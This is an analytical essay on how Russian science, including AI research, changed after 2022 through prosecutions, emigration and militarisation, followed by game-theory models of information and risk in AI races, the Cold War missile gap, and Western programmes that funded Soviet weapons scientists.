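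Russian scientists also face prosecution for reasons unrelated to foreign partners. In October 2026 a Moscow court sentenced Sofya Rosenfeld, a specialist in Arctic birds, to three and a half years in a penal colony for two donations of 1,000 roubles (about $12) each to the foundation of the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Mediazona's *Russia turns on its scientists* (2026) identifies more than ten similar cases against researchers in Moscow courts within six months.

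The state can stop people with access to official secrets from going abroad. For everyone else, travel has become slow and expensive. Direct flights to Europe and America ended, Russian bank cards stopped working there, and visas became hard to get. In *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (Science|Business, 2023), a scientist in Russia said that cost and visas were the main reasons for staying away from conferences, and that fear of a treason charge was not an important one. Andrey Kalinichev, a Russian-born research director in France, put more weight on the treason trials. Both are probably right about the people they know. But fear has spread well beyond weapons research. An American cancer researcher in the same report said that some former colleagues in Russia were afraid to take his calls.

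### The fall in papers

According to Science|Business, the number of conference papers with at least one author based in Russia fell from about 35,000 in 2021 to about 20,000 in 2022. By mid-November 2023, the count for that year was 10,597. These figures cover all fields and show the steepest fall in any measure of Russian science.

The first year's drop is also an imperfect measure of how many Russians stopped travelling. A third of it came from a single British series of physics conference proceedings, where papers by Russian authors fell from nearly 6,000 to 1,023. The publisher, IOP, was one of those that suspended sales in Russia, so some of the missing papers may have come from meetings inside Russia that could no longer publish with it.

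Joint papers fell less sharply, partly because they take longer to appear. The share of Russian papers with an American co-author fell from 10.1% in 2021 to 6.7% in 2023, and the share with a German one from 10% to 5.4%, according to Times Higher Education's *Russian research ‘increasingly isolated’ amid Ukraine war* (2024). In 2025, Science|Business' *Publication data sees Russian science increasingly isolated* reported that co-publication with Europe and the United States had still not recovered.

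The war and the sanctions did not cause all of the decline in Russian science. Russia's share of the world's papers began to shrink in 2019, three years before the invasion (LSE, 2024). Much of the earlier growth had come from a government programme to push Russian universities up the international rankings, and the end of that growth may explain part of the later fall.

There is less data on AI. Fortune (2022) reported soon after the invasion that Russian and American AI researchers wrote 911 papers together in 2021, three times as many as Russians wrote with Chinese colleagues (304). Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the years since.

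Russian AI papers have not disappeared. Skoltech (2026) says that its researchers have had more than 300 papers at ten leading AI and computer-science conferences since 2020, about 20% of Russia's contribution. If that percentage refers to the number of papers, the national total would be around 1,500, or some 250 a year. NeurIPS alone accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, so Russia had a small but visible presence at these conferences. Skoltech's announcement combines the years before and after the invasion, so it doesn't show whether Russian AI papers became rarer.

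The Russian government wants more Russian papers at top AI conferences. In 2022 the science ministry stopped considering conference attendance when it assessed scientists, but in February 2025 the economics ministry issued an official method for counting Russian papers at these conferences. A guide for researchers at St Petersburg Polytechnic University lists NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR among those that qualify. In AI, at least, the state seems to have decided that prestige abroad is worth the exposure. But NeurIPS now excludes affiliates of organisations on the US Treasury's SDN list, which includes Skoltech, Russia's leading AI university, so Skoltech's researchers may no longer be able to publish there.

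### How many scientists left

Estimates of how many scientists have left Russia vary from about 2,500 to 50,000, mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 270 | Academics whom journalists could identify as having left by August 2023 |
| About 2,500 | Researchers whose move since 2022 shows up in online career records |
| 6,000 to 10,000 | Sociologists' preliminary estimates of all the scientists who left after the invasion |
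| About 50,000 | The fall in the number of people working in Russian science over five years, for any reason |
| About 100,000 | IT specialists who left in 2022, most of them not researchers |

The first two figures come from the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe. Its journalists based the larger one on ORCID, a register in which researchers list their own jobs, so they missed anyone who had not registered or had not updated their entry. The figure of 2,500 is best read as a minimum.

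The figure of 50,000 comes from Valentin Parmon, a vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences. It includes people who retired, died or left science for better-paid work in Moscow, so it does not measure emigration. Parmon gave the figure in 2023, so most of the five years it covers came before the invasion.

The estimate of 6,000 to 10,000, which Orlova cites, is the most believable. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) cites a separate finding, by the sociologist Andrey Lovakov, that Russia has been losing about 0.8% of its active scholars a year, after subtracting arrivals. Russia has roughly 340,000 researchers, so that rate would mean a loss of about 2,700 a year, or 8,000 in three years, which is consistent with the estimate. Even this estimate is loose, because some of those who left have since gone back, which Orlova blames on Western visa rules, long security checks and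 a crowded academic job market.

The results of Ding's own study depend heavily on how it defines departure. The study tracks Russian scholars through the addresses on their papers and counts as departed those who gave only foreign addresses from 2014 onwards. Taken literally, this definition would leave out a physicist who published from Moscow until 2021 and from Berlin afterwards, someone most readers would want to count.

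AI lost more people than most fields. Computer science accounted for the most departures on Novaya Gazeta Europe's list of 270. Russia's own digital minister put the number of IT specialists who left at 100,000, about a tenth of the country's total, RFE/RL (2025) reported. These people had recent knowledge of Russian companies and laboratories, so for a year or two the war probably gave outsiders more informants on Russian AI than ever before.

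### What outsiders can still see

Russian companies still release models. T-Bank, an online bank, has published its T-lite and T-pro language models on Hugging Face. It built them by further training Alibaba's open Qwen models in Russian, which it says saves up to 90% of the cost of starting from scratch. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes these models and adds that some from Yandex and the state bank Sber are reportedly built on Chinese models too. This makes Russian AI easier to understand from abroad, because an analyst who has the Qwen weights already knows most of what is inside T-pro.

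There may be little more to find on the civilian side. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) calls Sber's GigaChat and similar projects niche products for the domestic market, especially the state. Russia cannot make advanced chips or legally import Western ones, so its companies struggle to train large models from scratch. A secret Russian rival to the best American models would therefore be surprising.

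Outsiders could see little of Russia's military AI research even when relations were better. In Defense One's *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War*, written soon after the invasion, the analyst Samuel Bendett noted that much of this research was classified and that civilian groups had little involvement. He and others had learned about it largely from Russian generals' articles, arms-export announcements and exhibitions such as Army-2021, where AI for command and control was a main theme. Public discussion of military AI died down after the invasion.

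They could not have learned much more from joint research. An American who wrote papers on image recognition with someone at MIPT would have learned nothing about a classified targeting system at a defence ministry institute.

The war has opened other sources of information. Ukrainian military intelligence takes apart crashed Russian drones, and in 2025 it reported that one called the V2U contained an Nvidia computer for recognising targets. Such components are better evidence of what the armed forces can do than anything exhibited at Army-2021. VSquare, a group of investigative journalists, has also described leaked files that assign dozens of students to units of Russian military intelligence.

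Outsiders lost far more in other fields. Western-funded sociologists and anthropologists can no longer do fieldwork in Russia, and Orlova writes that the country is becoming "invisible to the world". She mainly means the social sciences and humanities, and for them the description seems fair. Climate scientists have a similar complaint, because Russia has the largest share of the world's permafrost and they cannot study it by satellite alone.

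### Whether China took the West's place

Judging by signed agreements, Russia's turn to China looks dramatic. MIPT has signed more than 35 agreements since 2022, in AI, quantum technology and materials science. Skoltech has over 15 agreements with Chinese universities and research centres, and works on AI and quantum technology with Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The professor's colleague at Harbin may therefore find it easier to work with researchers in Moscow than with her.

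Orlova puts China's share of Russia's joint papers at 22% by 2026, more than that of any other country. Times Higher Education puts it at 7.4% for 2023, slightly lower than the year before, but as a share of all Russian papers. Orlova's figure is probably a share of internationally co-authored papers only, which would mean that the two sources describe much the same level of cooperation. Times Higher Education reports that two-thirds of Russian papers have no foreign author, so 7.4% of all papers is about 22% of those with one.

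China became Russia's largest scientific partner mostly because other countries withdrew. Its share of Russian papers was 7.1% before the invasion and has risen only slightly since, making up for very little of the lost collaboration with the United States and Germany.

Two obstacles may be holding back Russia's scientific cooperation with China. Russian scientists have seen colleagues arrested for allegedly helping China, so a Chinese partner is not obviously safer than an American one. Chinese companies fear American penalties, and The Russia Program reports that Chinese chip factories will not make processors for Russian designers. Russia gets more from Chinese AI by downloading open-weight models, which requires no signed agreement, than through joint work.

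### Drone courses and defence orders

There is plentiful evidence that Russian universities have taken on military tasks. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that 47 of the country's 50 best universities had urged students to sign contracts with the defence ministry, mostly to serve in its new drone forces, and that 32 offered courses in building or operating drones. Meduza's *Forty-seven of Russia’s 50 top universities are advertising Defense Ministry contracts* (2026) summarises the investigation and cites a report that the science minister told rectors at least 2% of their students must sign. That would be about 44,000 people, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The rise of ‘drone studies’* (2026).

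Recruiters began with the best technical universities in December 2025, and T-invariant's *New mobilization begins with students* (2026) names MIPT as the most prominent case. Recruiters told students that they would face conscription into the infantry anyway, and that drone operators sit at control panels dozens of kilometres from the front. Some universities offered extra pay or threatened to bar students from retaking failed exams.

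All of this evidence concerns soldiers. A student who leaves a machine-learning course to fly drones has stopped doing research for reasons unrelated to the loss of foreign partners. The new drone degrees are more relevant. T-invariant's *“Aerokitties” Fly in Swarms* (2025) describes them as part of a national programme that is officially civilian but also funds military enterprises. A spokesperson for MIPT listed irrigation and search-and-rescue among the careers open to its graduates. However, these courses train future engineers, so they are weak evidence of what established researchers are doing.

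The evidence on researchers is much thinner. Gennady Krasnikov, head of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told President Putin in 2025 that the academy had resumed a defence research programme at the end of 2023. The work is coordinated with the country's chief weapons designers and has produced what he called a unique result in hypersonics (www1.ru, 2025). Some academy scientists therefore do more military work than they did in 2022, but he did not say how many in those remarks, and the result he cited was in hypersonics rather than AI.

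*Struggling, Not Crumbling*, a study of Russian defence AI by the British institute RUSI, mentions AI laboratories at MIPT, Skoltech and other universities alongside several hundred institutes and design bureaus that work directly for the armed forces. Chatham House, another British institute, finds that military innovation in Russia still relies mostly on such Soviet-era bodies. Even if university researchers have shifted into defence, their work there could be small compared with that of the state's own institutes.

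In interviews, Russian academics described responding to the wartime restrictions in other ways. They protected their teaching, avoided "problematic" topics, or left their universities (Times Higher Education, *Russian academics focus on teaching amid wartime pressures*, 2025). The interviews are weak evidence that few took up weapons research, since anyone who had would be unlikely to tell an interviewer abroad. But they do show that scientists who lose their freedom to travel and publish have alternatives to weapons research.

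### Isolation or the war

If many Russian researchers have moved to military projects since 2022, there are at least three reasons to think that most would have done so even if they had kept all their Western partners.

Russian laboratories that needed money in 2023 needed it mainly because Russia was underfunding civilian science. The EU's research programmes had paid Russian participants €14 million in the seven years to 2020, or €2 million a year. Russia planned to spend more than 6% of its national income, or well over $100 billion, on defence in 2025, according to *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry* (Boulègue, 2025). Western partners also gave Russians access to instruments, ideas and prestige, which were worth far more than the grants.

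Conscription also gave researchers a reason to move from universities to the defence industry. When Russia mobilised reservists in September 2022, it exempted defence industry workers and many IT specialists, but not academic researchers. A 30-year-old who studied neural networks at a university could make himself much less likely to be called up by taking a job at a missile factory.

The timing also fits the war better than the loss of Western partners. Western institutions left in the spring of 2022, but the academy's defence programme restarted only at the end of 2023, and the drive to recruit students came in late 2025, when the army wanted drone operators. If losing partners were the main cause, the change should have begun sooner, although scientists do need time to finish old projects and find new ones.

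Ukrainian scientists have lived through the same war, but their ties with the West grew while Russia's collapsed. Ding finds that those who stayed at home still turned towards applied and strategic subjects connected with the country's needs, a shift that isolation can't explain. This is only a rough comparison with Russia, because Ukrainians are defending their own cities and because "strategic" research in Ding's data includes reconstruction as well as military work. The data would not include secret work from either country.

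None of this rules out a role for the restrictions. Orlova thinks that sanctions accelerated the militarisation of Russian science, though she insists that they do not explain it alone. Dezhina (2025), writing in a Russian journal, also links the state's "mobilisation regime" for science to the pressure of sanctions. The most plausible mechanism is that isolation takes away scientists' alternatives to military work. A physicist who can't get a visa, a fellowship in Germany or time on an instrument at CERN has less reason to turn down a defence order. Western governments relied on the same reasoning when they paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work in the 1990s. The break probably made the Russian state's offers somewhat harder to refuse, but there is no good way to say by how much.

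Comparing researchers within one field, such as computer vision, would give better evidence, because they all faced the same war and the same draft. If those who had worked mostly with Westerners took up more defence work after 2022 than those who had worked mostly with other Russians, lost cooperation would be a likely cause. But the first group also found it easier to emigrate, and the FSB may be slower to trust those of them who stayed, so the comparison could miss a real effect. It would also be hard to carry out because defence orders are secret.

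It would also need a record of who was doing military work before the invasion. The Jamestown Foundation's *Western Funding Supported Russian Scientists Connected to the Military-Industrial Complex* argues that institutes were already helping Russia's arms makers while they received Western money. If so, some of the researchers who seem to have moved into defence after losing their foreign partners were already working in it.

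## Whether knowing less about a rival makes an AI race more dangerous

If the restrictions leave Washington and Beijing knowing less about each other's AI, whether the danger increases depends on how governments and companies act when they know little about a rival. Some game theorists have found that rivals who know more about each other can end up taking greater risks, whereas critics of the restrictions usually assume that a government with little information will fear the worst and speed up.

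### The worst-case argument

A government that doesn't know how advanced a rival's AI is may race against a country that is far behind, or hold back while a strong rival overtakes it. Most governments would consider being overtaken much worse, so they plan for the upper end of what the rival might have. The rival sees them speeding up and speeds up too.

Suppose a country would lose 100 units if a rival overtook it, and would have to spend 10 on a crash programme to prevent that. The programme is worth starting if the chance that the rival is close exceeds 10%. A government that puts the chance at 20% will start it, but with perfect information about its rival it would race only one time in five, when it needed to. A government that puts the chance at 5% would not race without better information, and with perfect information would race one time in twenty. Although these numbers are invented,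 the example shows that better information prevents racing only by governments that are already alarmed.

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches humans at most mental work. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the case for such a project assumes that America's adversaries are racing too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear to be racing. They also argue that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead.

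Missiles were not always easy to count either.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). By February 1960 the agencies had cut the estimate to 140–200 launchers in mid-1961. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares that lower estimate with the numbers analysts later established.

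| Soviet ICBM launchers in the middle of | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' estimate, February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force's estimate | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The agencies knew a fair amount about the missile because they could monitor its test flights. In 1959 a panel of experts got its weight and the size of its warhead about right. But nobody could search most of the Soviet Union for launch sites, and analysts decided that finding none did not mean there were none. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and the CIA's analysts accepted this as fact. But Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The first ones were enormous and used fuel that could not stay in the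 tank for long.

American spy satellites sent back their first usable pictures in August 1960, and by the summer of 1961 they showed launch sites under construction for the new model. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that spring that the missile gap was a hoax. In September the agencies made a "sharp downward revision", to 10–25 launchers. Their new estimate, which the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), predicted 75–125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

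The missile gap is good evidence that poor visibility can produce huge overestimates, but not everyone assumed the worst. Poor information seems to have let each agency believe what suited it. In June 1961 the Air Force, which ran America's own ICBM programme and had the most to gain from an alarming number, thought the Soviets had at least 120 launchers, while the Army and Navy thought they had "a few". Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that while the uncertainty lasted "Air Force generals could argue the worst-case scenario". British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, came closer to the truth.

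The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American agencies later underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy, and did so for far longer than the missile gap had lasted (Wohlstetter, 1974). An underestimate is less likely than an overestimate to start a race, though it may cause a panic when it is discovered.

The evidence that corrected the numbers came from satellites, intercepted signals and a spy, not from scientific exchange. So even if knowing less about a rival is dangerous, as the worst-case argument claims, joint research may not be the remedy.

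### A model in which knowledge adds risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached the opposite conclusion with a simple model. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four other quantities:

- x is a team's capability, drawn at random from the range 0 to µ, with every value equally likely.
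- µ is the highest possible capability. When µ is large, skill matters more than shortcuts.
- s is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team scores x − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

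How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. Under private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Under public information, everyone knows everyone's. With two teams, the formulas are:

private information: s = x / (1 + e)

public information: s = Δ / e

Here Δ is the gap in capability between the teams. The public formula gives the stronger team's level of safety, which is the level that matters because the stronger team always wins. In both formulas, a result above 1 means the team takes full precautions.

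Suppose two bitter rivals, with e = 1 and µ = 2, have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4. Under private information, the stronger team chooses s = 1.6 / 2 = 0.8, because a capable team can be careful and still probably win. It wins, and the risk of disaster is 20%.

Under public information, the same team knows that its rival is only 0.2 behind. It also knows that the rival would drop every precaution for any chance of winning, because with e = 1, losing is worth 0 to the rival even if the winner's AI works. Without precautions, the rival would score 1.4. To avoid being overtaken, the leader has to match that score by cutting its safety to 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 80%.

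Knowledge has the opposite effect when the teams are far apart:

| Capabilities | Risk if private | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 (both strong, close) | 20% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 (far apart) | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 (both weak) | 75% | 60% |

Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is 1/3 under private information and 5/12 under public information. Under private information, the risk is high only when the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. Under public information, it is high whenever the two teams are close in capability, which happens more often. If µ rises to 4, so that skill matters more, the average risk falls to about 8% under private information but only to 23% under public information.

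In the safest version of the model, the teams don't know their own capability. With e = 1 and µ = 2, they take full precautions and the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew which methods would lead to powerful AI. It describes today's companies much less accurately, because they test their models constantly.

Armstrong and colleagues write in their report's abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but this isn't always true under their own formulas. For two teams with moderate enmity (e = 0.5) and µ = 1, the risk is 56% under private information and 42% under public information. At this enmity level, disclosure makes two teams safer whenever µ is below about 1.7. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the body of the report.

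Enmity also matters more than information in this model. In the example with µ = 2, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 33% to 19% under private information and from 42% to 23% under public information. Two moderately hostile teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than two bitter enemies that each know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries and merging projects, and they admit that secrecy can hinder trust.

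Scientific cooperation could therefore reduce the danger if it makes rivals less hostile, even while it reveals capabilities that would be better hidden. But it is unclear whether cooperation has that effect. Relations between the American and Chinese governments soured even though scientists from the two countries had worked together more and more for decades.

The effect of secrecy also depends on the number of competitors. With five bitterly hostile teams instead of two, the risk is about 67% whether or not they know each other's capabilities. The United States and China each have several companies near the front, so secrecy between the two countries might reduce the risk less than the two-team example suggests.

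### How decisive the race is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but made the outcome uncertain. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the probability that state 1 beats state 2 is:

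P(1 wins) = exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂))

The new quantity, m, is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each side has an even chance however much effort it makes. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the best performer always wins, as in the older model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small shortcut is more likely to win the race. They also found that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main simulation, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public and private information are equally risky when m is about 6, and public information is safer when m is lower.

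When luck matters more, two evenly matched rivals who know they are close have less to gain from shortcuts, so they quickly become more careful. If each state knows only its own strength, much of the danger comes from weak states, which are slower to change their behaviour.

Disclosure therefore helps most when one side is far ahead or luck largely determines the outcome, and does the most harm when two hostile rivals are close and small advantages decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that small advantages tend to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. On this view, openness is safest early in a race, while secrecy may be safer near the end.

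The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* complicates the advice about rivals who are far apart. The paper finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same model, a larger gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. A government that learns it is far behind such a rival might gamble instead of giving up.

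Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases in support of their model:

| | Rivals close | One side far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's secret nuclear weapons: low risk | The missile gap: high risk |
| Public information | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | States that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that American leaders built missiles hastily because they believed they were far behind. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing its real strength. In 1961, the United States had 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. But by September 1961, American agencies already knew how few missiles the Soviets had, and the United States built nearly all of its 1,000 missiles after that. Commitments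 made during the scare may explain some of the later build-up, but ignorance of Soviet strength can't explain all of it.

The cases illustrate the model better than they test it. Sputnik and the missile gap involved the same two countries in the same years, and even the same Soviet rocket, yet the table lists one as public information and the other as private. Missile counts also provide little evidence about whether anyone neglected safety, which the model is meant to predict.

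It is hard to say where AI belongs in this table. The best Chinese and American models are fairly close on independent tests, which suggests the first column, where public information is riskier than private information. Nobody has a good way to measure m for AI. A lead of a few months would be nearly worthless if rivals could always catch up, but decisive if the leader could use its AI to build better AI faster than anyone else.

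Outsiders can still test released models after joint research ends, so restrictions on universities are unlikely to create much secrecy, even if secrecy is desirable.

### Capability, safety practice and intention

Both models assume that nobody is systematically wrong. Even when capabilities are private, each team knows the range of its rival's possible capabilities and how likely each value is. In 1960, by contrast, Americans were badly wrong about the likely number of Soviet launchers. Suppose a team with a capability of 1.6 faces a rival at 0.4 but believes the rival is at 1.4. With e = 1, it cuts its safety to 0.2 and creates an 80% risk of disaster, even though it could have won with full precautions. The worst-case argument is mainly about such mistakes, so the two models do not refute it, although accurate information can also be dangerous when rivals really are close.

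In the models, capability is also the only thing a team might need to find out, because the team can work out how careful its rival will be from the rival's capability and enmity. Real governments can't do that, and knowing a rival's safety practices could help even where knowing its capability does harm.

If two teams have moderate enmity (e = 0.5) and a publicly known gap of 0.2, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Its expected payoff is 0.4, and the weaker team's is 0.2. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. But the weaker team would be tempted to cheat, because by cutting its safety to just under 0.8 it could win the race and raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8. The leader can risk taking full precautions only if it would see the cheating in time to respond.

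Agreements to slow down are harder to keep when rivals see each other's work only after a delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that make such an agreement but observe each other's internal systems late. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the more attractive it is to break the agreement. *The IAEA Solution* describes a different bargain, in which the weaker side gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The two main models leave out the possibility of sharing knowledge in exchange for not racing.

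Academic partners can provide only some of the information such agreements would require. The professor's colleague at Harbin could tell her which safety methods his group uses and perhaps what Chinese researchers think of the risks, but not whether Moonshot skipped a safety test to meet a release date.

Information about safety can also reveal capability. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it set up a project to help defenders fix them. The warning also showed competitors that Anthropic could build such a model. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

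*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof that its AI is dangerous, and a rival that then decides whether to speed up. The proof makes rushing look riskier but also suggests that the laboratory has made progress. The rival sometimes speeds up if the proof is a strong enough sign of a lead that it could still close. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they withhold such proof more often.

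In Ding's model, voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident as long as a laboratory's only reward for warning others is that they fix the danger. The laboratory would also suffer from an accident, so it has no reason to issue a warning that does more harm than good. If someone pays laboratories to issue warnings, the risk may not fall, because some may issue them even when the harm from the rival's response outweighs the benefit.

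Intentions are even harder to observe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a country that everyone knows is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. Its rival doesn't know whether the country would use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. Better information about the AI itself would not reassure the rival, and might hasten a confrontation by showing how soon the advantage will arrive.

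The missile gap was partly a mistake of this kind. US intelligence agencies understood the Soviet missile well but did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build so few. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, analysts put virtually all of their effort in such estimates into Soviet capabilities. They more often assumed Soviet intentions than examined them, and sometimes assumed the worst.

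Academic partners can seldom help a country learn what its rival intends to do with AI. A professor in Harbin may have a sense of what his government wants to fund, but he does not know what China's leaders would do with an AI far ahead of America's, and they may not have decided. Official talks between the two governments are a more natural place to ask, although each side has reason to doubt the other's answers.

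## What Soviet weapons scientists show about cooperation and military work

The best-studied evidence on whether losing foreign partners pushes researchers into military work comes from the 1990s and early 2000s, when Western governments and foundations paid tens of thousands of scientists in the former Soviet Union to do civilian research. Those scientists were gaining foreign partners, so their experience bears on today's restrictions only if losing partners has roughly the opposite effect.

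### Five ways into military work

A researcher who loses foreign ties could end up working for the military in at least five ways:

- A foreign grant paid part of his salary. When it ends, a defence institute may be the only place still hiring.
- He keeps his salary but loses the joint papers, fellowships and invitations that a civilian career depends on, so defence work now offers better prospects.
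- He was working abroad and has to go home, where the armed forces are the main employer in his field.
- His foreign colleagues disapproved of weapons research, or would have stopped working with him if he took it up. Once they are gone, he no longer has to consider their opinion.
- The state becomes his only source of money, equipment and permission to travel, and he can't afford to refuse what it asks of him.

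A scientist can move into military work only if someone wants him for it and can pay him. He could also, for example, find a new civilian partner, emigrate or leave science for business.

It matters which of the five applies. If a scientist mainly needs the income, a grant from his own government should keep him in civilian research as well as a foreign one would. It should work less well than a foreign grant if he mainly cares what his foreign colleagues think.

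### Qian Xuesen

The most famous forced return was that of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer who went to the United States as a student in 1935. He became a professor at the California Institute of Technology, helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and worked on rockets for the American armed forces during the Second World War. In 1945 he went to Germany with an American military mission and questioned the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

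In June 1950 the government withdrew Qian's security clearance because it believed he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. He decided to leave for China, but customs officers seized his papers and immigration agents arrested him. For the next five years the government had an order to deport him but would not let him leave, apparently so that his knowledge would become outdated. It released him in 1955, during talks with China about American prisoners.

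A year later Qian was running China's new missile research academy, and in 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, who had been under secretary of the Navy when Qian lost his clearance, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Qian's case shows that a government can drive a first-rate scientist into a rival's weapons programme by treating him as a spy. His application for citizenship suggests that he would otherwise have stayed. But he was already a military researcher, so losing his American ties changed which country he built missiles for rather than turning a civilian scientist into a weapons designer.

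Qian's case also can't show how often scientists who are forced home go on to build weapons. He is famous because he built missiles, while scientists who went home to teach are mostly forgotten. Other scientists joined China's weapons programmes without being forced home. The physicist Deng Jiaxian left the United States in 1950, soon after finishing his doctorate, and later led the design of China's first atomic bomb. The missile programme didn't depend on Qian alone either, since China's first ballistic missile was a copy of one the Soviet Union had supplied.

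### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work

Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. In March 1992 Igor Domaradskij, a former director at the Soviet biological weapons institute in Obolensk, was so desperate for work that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. A year later he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a region of Russia, and reportedly got no reply. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, bases this account on Domaradskij's memoir. It also quotes a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 scientists from the Soviet germ-weapons organisation had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that wanted such weapons.

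American nuclear weapons scientists soon learned how badly off their Russian counterparts were. Some scientists from the two countries had met in 1988, when their governments measured each other's test explosions, and they began exchanging visits almost as soon as the Soviet Union dissolved. The visits gave Washington a first-hand view of conditions inside the Russian laboratories, but the American visitors had little money to offer.

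The money came mainly through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create in 1992. It opened in Moscow in March 1994, after a long quarrel between President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament had held it up. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, describe how a project got its money:

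1. A Russian institute proposed civilian research and listed the scientists who would do it, with their specialties and experience.
2. The Russian government approved the proposal, and the ISTC passed it to the countries that might pay.
3. American reviewers judged the science, checked whether the results could have military uses, and estimated what share of the team had worked on weapons of mass destruction.
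4. The ISTC's board decided which projects to fund.
5. The ISTC paid the scientists directly into their own bank accounts, free of tax.

The direct payments mattered because they kept institutes from taking a large cut. The United States paid for a whole project only if most of the team were weapons scientists, but it welcomed some civilian colleagues who could help the weapons scientists enter new fields. The average project cost about $320,000 and lasted two and a half years. By mid-1998 the ISTC had supported 21,000 scientists and engineers, more than the two main American nuclear weapons laboratories employed together.

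Alessi was the first American member of the ISTC's board and Lehman was its chairman, so it is no surprise that they call it a success. They admit it could not guarantee that nobody would go to a country seeking nuclear weapons, because "some people have their price." Their main evidence is that thousands of scientists stayed at home and did peaceful research. But they also write that most of them wanted to stay anyway, so it is hard to know how many stayed because of the money.

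### A survey at twenty institutes

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) tried to find out whether the money made a difference. Deborah Yarsike Ball was an analyst at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber is a sociologist. The State Department funded their survey to evaluate the ISTC, but they write that department officials never pressed them to shape the results.

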